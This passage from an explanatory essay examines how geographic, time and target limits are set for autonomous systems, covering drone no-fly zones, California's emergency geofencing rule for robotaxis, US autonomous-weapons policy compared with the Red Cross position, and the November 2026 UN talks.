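The US government may also add more official zones under FAA (2026), a proposal published in May that would let owners of certain sites request restrictions on drone flights. The sites Congress identified include oil refineries, chemical facilities, amusement parks and state prisons, so the pump operator's employer could apply. The FAA could consider aviation safety, national and homeland security, and the protection of people and property on the ground.

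A restriction of this kind would put a boundary around the plant on the official map but give the plant no new power to stop a drone that crosses it. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM, Two-Tier Framework for Drone Restrictions* reports that the restriction would not authorise geofencing, jamming or capturing drones. The state would draw the zone, the operator would have to obey it, and the maker would be involved only if it chose to build in a warning or a block.

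The state is the best body to draw the zones, since it can weigh the plant's interests against those of other airspace users and publish one version for everyone. But a published map doesn't stop a drone from entering a zone, and the operator may misread it. The aircraft can enforce the boundary, but it can't judge whether a fire brigade has good reason to cross it. The best arrangement is probably an official zone that the aircraft enforces by default and that an identified operator, who knows the purpose of the flight, can unlock, with each unlocking recorded. DJI's old system came close to this. Its main weakness was that a private company decided who could fly where.

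### California's two-minute rule

California lets emergency officials send instructions to the company that runs a driverless taxi, because the taxi has no driver to warn. Under the state law, as reproduced by FindLaw, an "emergency geofencing message" identifies a place and directs an autonomous vehicle to leave or avoid it because of an emergency. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send one, and can identify the place by street address, junction, coordinates or any other customary method.

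The company must direct its fleet to leave the area within two minutes of receiving the message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state adopted the regulations on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, as Digital Policy Alert records. In a statement quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the DMV warns that vehicles violating the restriction may face permit limits or suspension. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

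Before this, a passenger chose the destination and the company decided everything else. Now someone who is neither in the car nor employed by the company can, during the trip, add a hard constraint that overrides the passenger's instruction. If her destination is inside the closed area, the car has to leave her somewhere else or wait.

A car at 25 miles an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. The Waymo that drove into a police operation in Los Angeles was in the area for only about 15 seconds, so a message sent as it turned in would very likely have arrived too late. If the police had sent one when they first closed the street, it could have kept the car away.

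The wording also leaves the company to decide how large an area to close when a message gives only a street address. If it closes only one building's frontage, a car may stop among the fire hoses, but closing ten blocks may strand passengers who were in no danger. The DMV's summary could also mean either that the company has two minutes to send the order or that the cars have two minutes to get out. If a car is stuck behind a fire engine, the company could meet the first deadline and still miss the second.

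The law defines the senders broadly, so messages are quick to send but harder to authenticate. A prankster imitating a dispatcher might clear a district of robotaxis. The company has to check the sender within the same two minutes, preferably through a channel it has already set up with the emergency services.

### What a commander must decide

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the weapon relies on its sensors and on target characteristics that people set beforehand, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Similarly, the pump robot's operator didn't name individual pumps when ordering the overnight mission.

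The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. People who authorise or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

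The directive is more specific about area and time. Testing must show that a weapon can complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

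The word "appropriate" allows the policy to cover both a gun that has seconds to hit a missile and a drone that searches for hours. It also makes violations hard to identify, because two officers could disagree about whether ten seconds of thought was appropriate without either misreading the text. Because the directive is department policy, a later Secretary of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress.

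The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for stricter, legally binding rules since 2021. It proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, as well as all those that target people, and restricting the rest in several ways.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Rules out no type, including people | Never people; other targets limited, for example to objects that are military by nature |
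| Duration and area | Whatever the commander intends; the weapon must stop or ask if it cannot comply | Limited so that a person can judge the specific attack |
| Scale | No separate limit | Limited |
| Setting | Covered by the commander's other limits | Limited, for example to places without civilians |
| Supervision | "Appropriate" human judgement | Effective supervision, with time to intervene and switch the weapon off |

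The directive and the Red Cross would both have people fix the area and the time. The main difference is that the directive requires the weapon to keep to the commander's limits, while the Red Cross would also restrict which limits she may set. Under the directive, a commander could in principle choose a very large area and a very long time, provided she used appropriate care and obeyed the law of war.

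### Why area and duration matter

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy military trucks. Its software might mistake some civilian trucks for military ones, and one such truck appears, on average, per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. If she allows the weapon 100 square kilometres for two hours, the expected number of these trucks is

0.001 × 100 × 2 = 0.2,

and the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. With 4 square kilometres and half an hour, the expected number is 0.002 and the chance is about 0.2 percent.

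Each mission under the smaller limits carries about one hundredth of the risk, but she would need 100 of them to search the same area for the same time, which brings the total chance back to 18 percent. Tighter limits reduce the danger for a given amount of searching only if somebody checks the area again before each mission. If she notices four of every five civilian trucks and holds the weapon back, the total chance falls to about 4 percent.

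The calculation assumes that trucks arrive independently at a steady rate. A column of refugees would break that assumption, and an operator relying on an old estimate would have to check again to notice the change. A limit on scale reduces the harm if the operator misses it. If the weapon can strike only once before it has to report, misjudging the column leads to one mistaken strike instead of twenty.

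### A map in Sweden

In September 2026, software on a Swedish drone chose a target within an area that people had mapped. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on their map to bomb the target.

The arrangement is close to what those who favour limits have in mind, but a map fixes only the area. People still have to decide what counts as a target, how long the drone may search and how often it may strike. The map's value also depends on whether civilians can enter the area after the map is drawn.

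A demonstration can show that software can choose and hit a target this way. It is very weak evidence of reliability, since even a drone that hit the right target only one time in twenty might succeed on a single attempt. A better test would include objects the drone should leave alone, such as an ambulance parked next to a military truck.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can prevent an agreement.

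Their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after overnight talks. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

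The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. A month earlier, according to the Red Cross, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

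It is a modest step, since the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, and the instrument's legal status is still unsettled. Until at least 2028, a commander's duties will depend on the existing law of war and her country's policy.

Much of the reporting blames Russia for weakening the outcome. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Guardian, describes Russian delegates prolonging the negotiations, but adds that the United States didn't support binding rules either. Ukraine was among the states that backed a new protocol or would accept one, so even a country fighting a war in which such weapons are a growing concern can be open to legal limits.

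Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports. Supporters could then agree on strong rules without Russia's consent, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the rules would bind only countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

### Setting limits or judging each attack

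Some argue that a commander who fixes the area, time and type of target has made the decision herself, and the weapon only carries it out. Ships' defensive guns already work this way, because a missile can arrive before anyone could approve each shot. Hepworth and colleagues argue that an enemy can also jam the radio link needed for approval.

Supporters of this view also doubt that approving each attack involves much judgement. If software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, she has a minute for each, and after several hours of good proposals she may approve them almost automatically. A commander who spends a morning studying an area and setting limits may exercise more judgement than an officer who approves 400 targets one by one.

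Artillery gunners often can't see who is near the place where a shell will land, but they choose that place. A commander who sets limits leaves that choice to the software, so her uncertainty depends partly on how the software classifies what it finds. She may understand that classification much less well than the path of a shell.

The other side holds that a person has to judge each attack because whether it is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Suppose a weapon is authorized to attack military trucks in a certain valley until noon, and at eleven one of them stops beside a school bus. The truck meets every condition the commander set, but destroying it could still be unlawful. Like the delivery robot's operator who forgot to mention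 the school crossing, the commander gave instructions that didn't cover the situation the machine met.

The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

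The disagreement is smaller where civilians are unlikely to be present. If a weapon attacks only incoming missiles over open sea, for example, fixed limits can cover nearly everything that matters. The disagreement is much larger in a town, where no commander could list every situation in which attacking a permitted target would be wrong. The two positions also become more alike as the limits tighten. A commander who reduces the area and time until they cover only one truck for ten seconds is in effect approving each attack.

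### What evidence could settle

Several parts of the dispute are factual. Researchers could measure how often software and trained people choose the wrong target in the same conditions, including weather and terrain that are new to the software. They could also measure how often an area changes between the order and the strike, to find out how long a commander's limits stay valid.

Exercises that include known false targets could show how much individual approval achieves. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and five are wrong. Officers given a minute for each decision might reject four of the five, while officers given five seconds might reject only one. In that case, a rule that required approval without setting a minimum time would achieve little. The tests should also count the correct targets that officers reject, because a missile they fail to stop can also kill people.

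Evidence from real wars is harder to obtain. According to Anews, public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Armies also have reasons to keep such details secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether a mistaken strike resulted from software, careless approval or badly chosen limits.

Better evidence would still leave a moral disagreement. Some people think it is wrong for a machine to select a human being to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because nobody has considered that person's life before ending it. Others think the number of innocent deaths matters most, so they would consider it wrong to insist on human judgement if that led to more civilian deaths. Error rates can show how many people would die under each principle, but not how many deaths are acceptable.

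People on either side could test their position by asking whether they would change their minds if trials showed the opposite of what they expect. Someone who would accept a weapon with a tenth of a soldier's error rate objects mainly on factual grounds. The Red Cross's proposals reflect both factual and ethical objections. Better testing could move a particular weapon out of the "unpredictable" category, but the proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on ethical grounds, so no test result would be enough to lift it.
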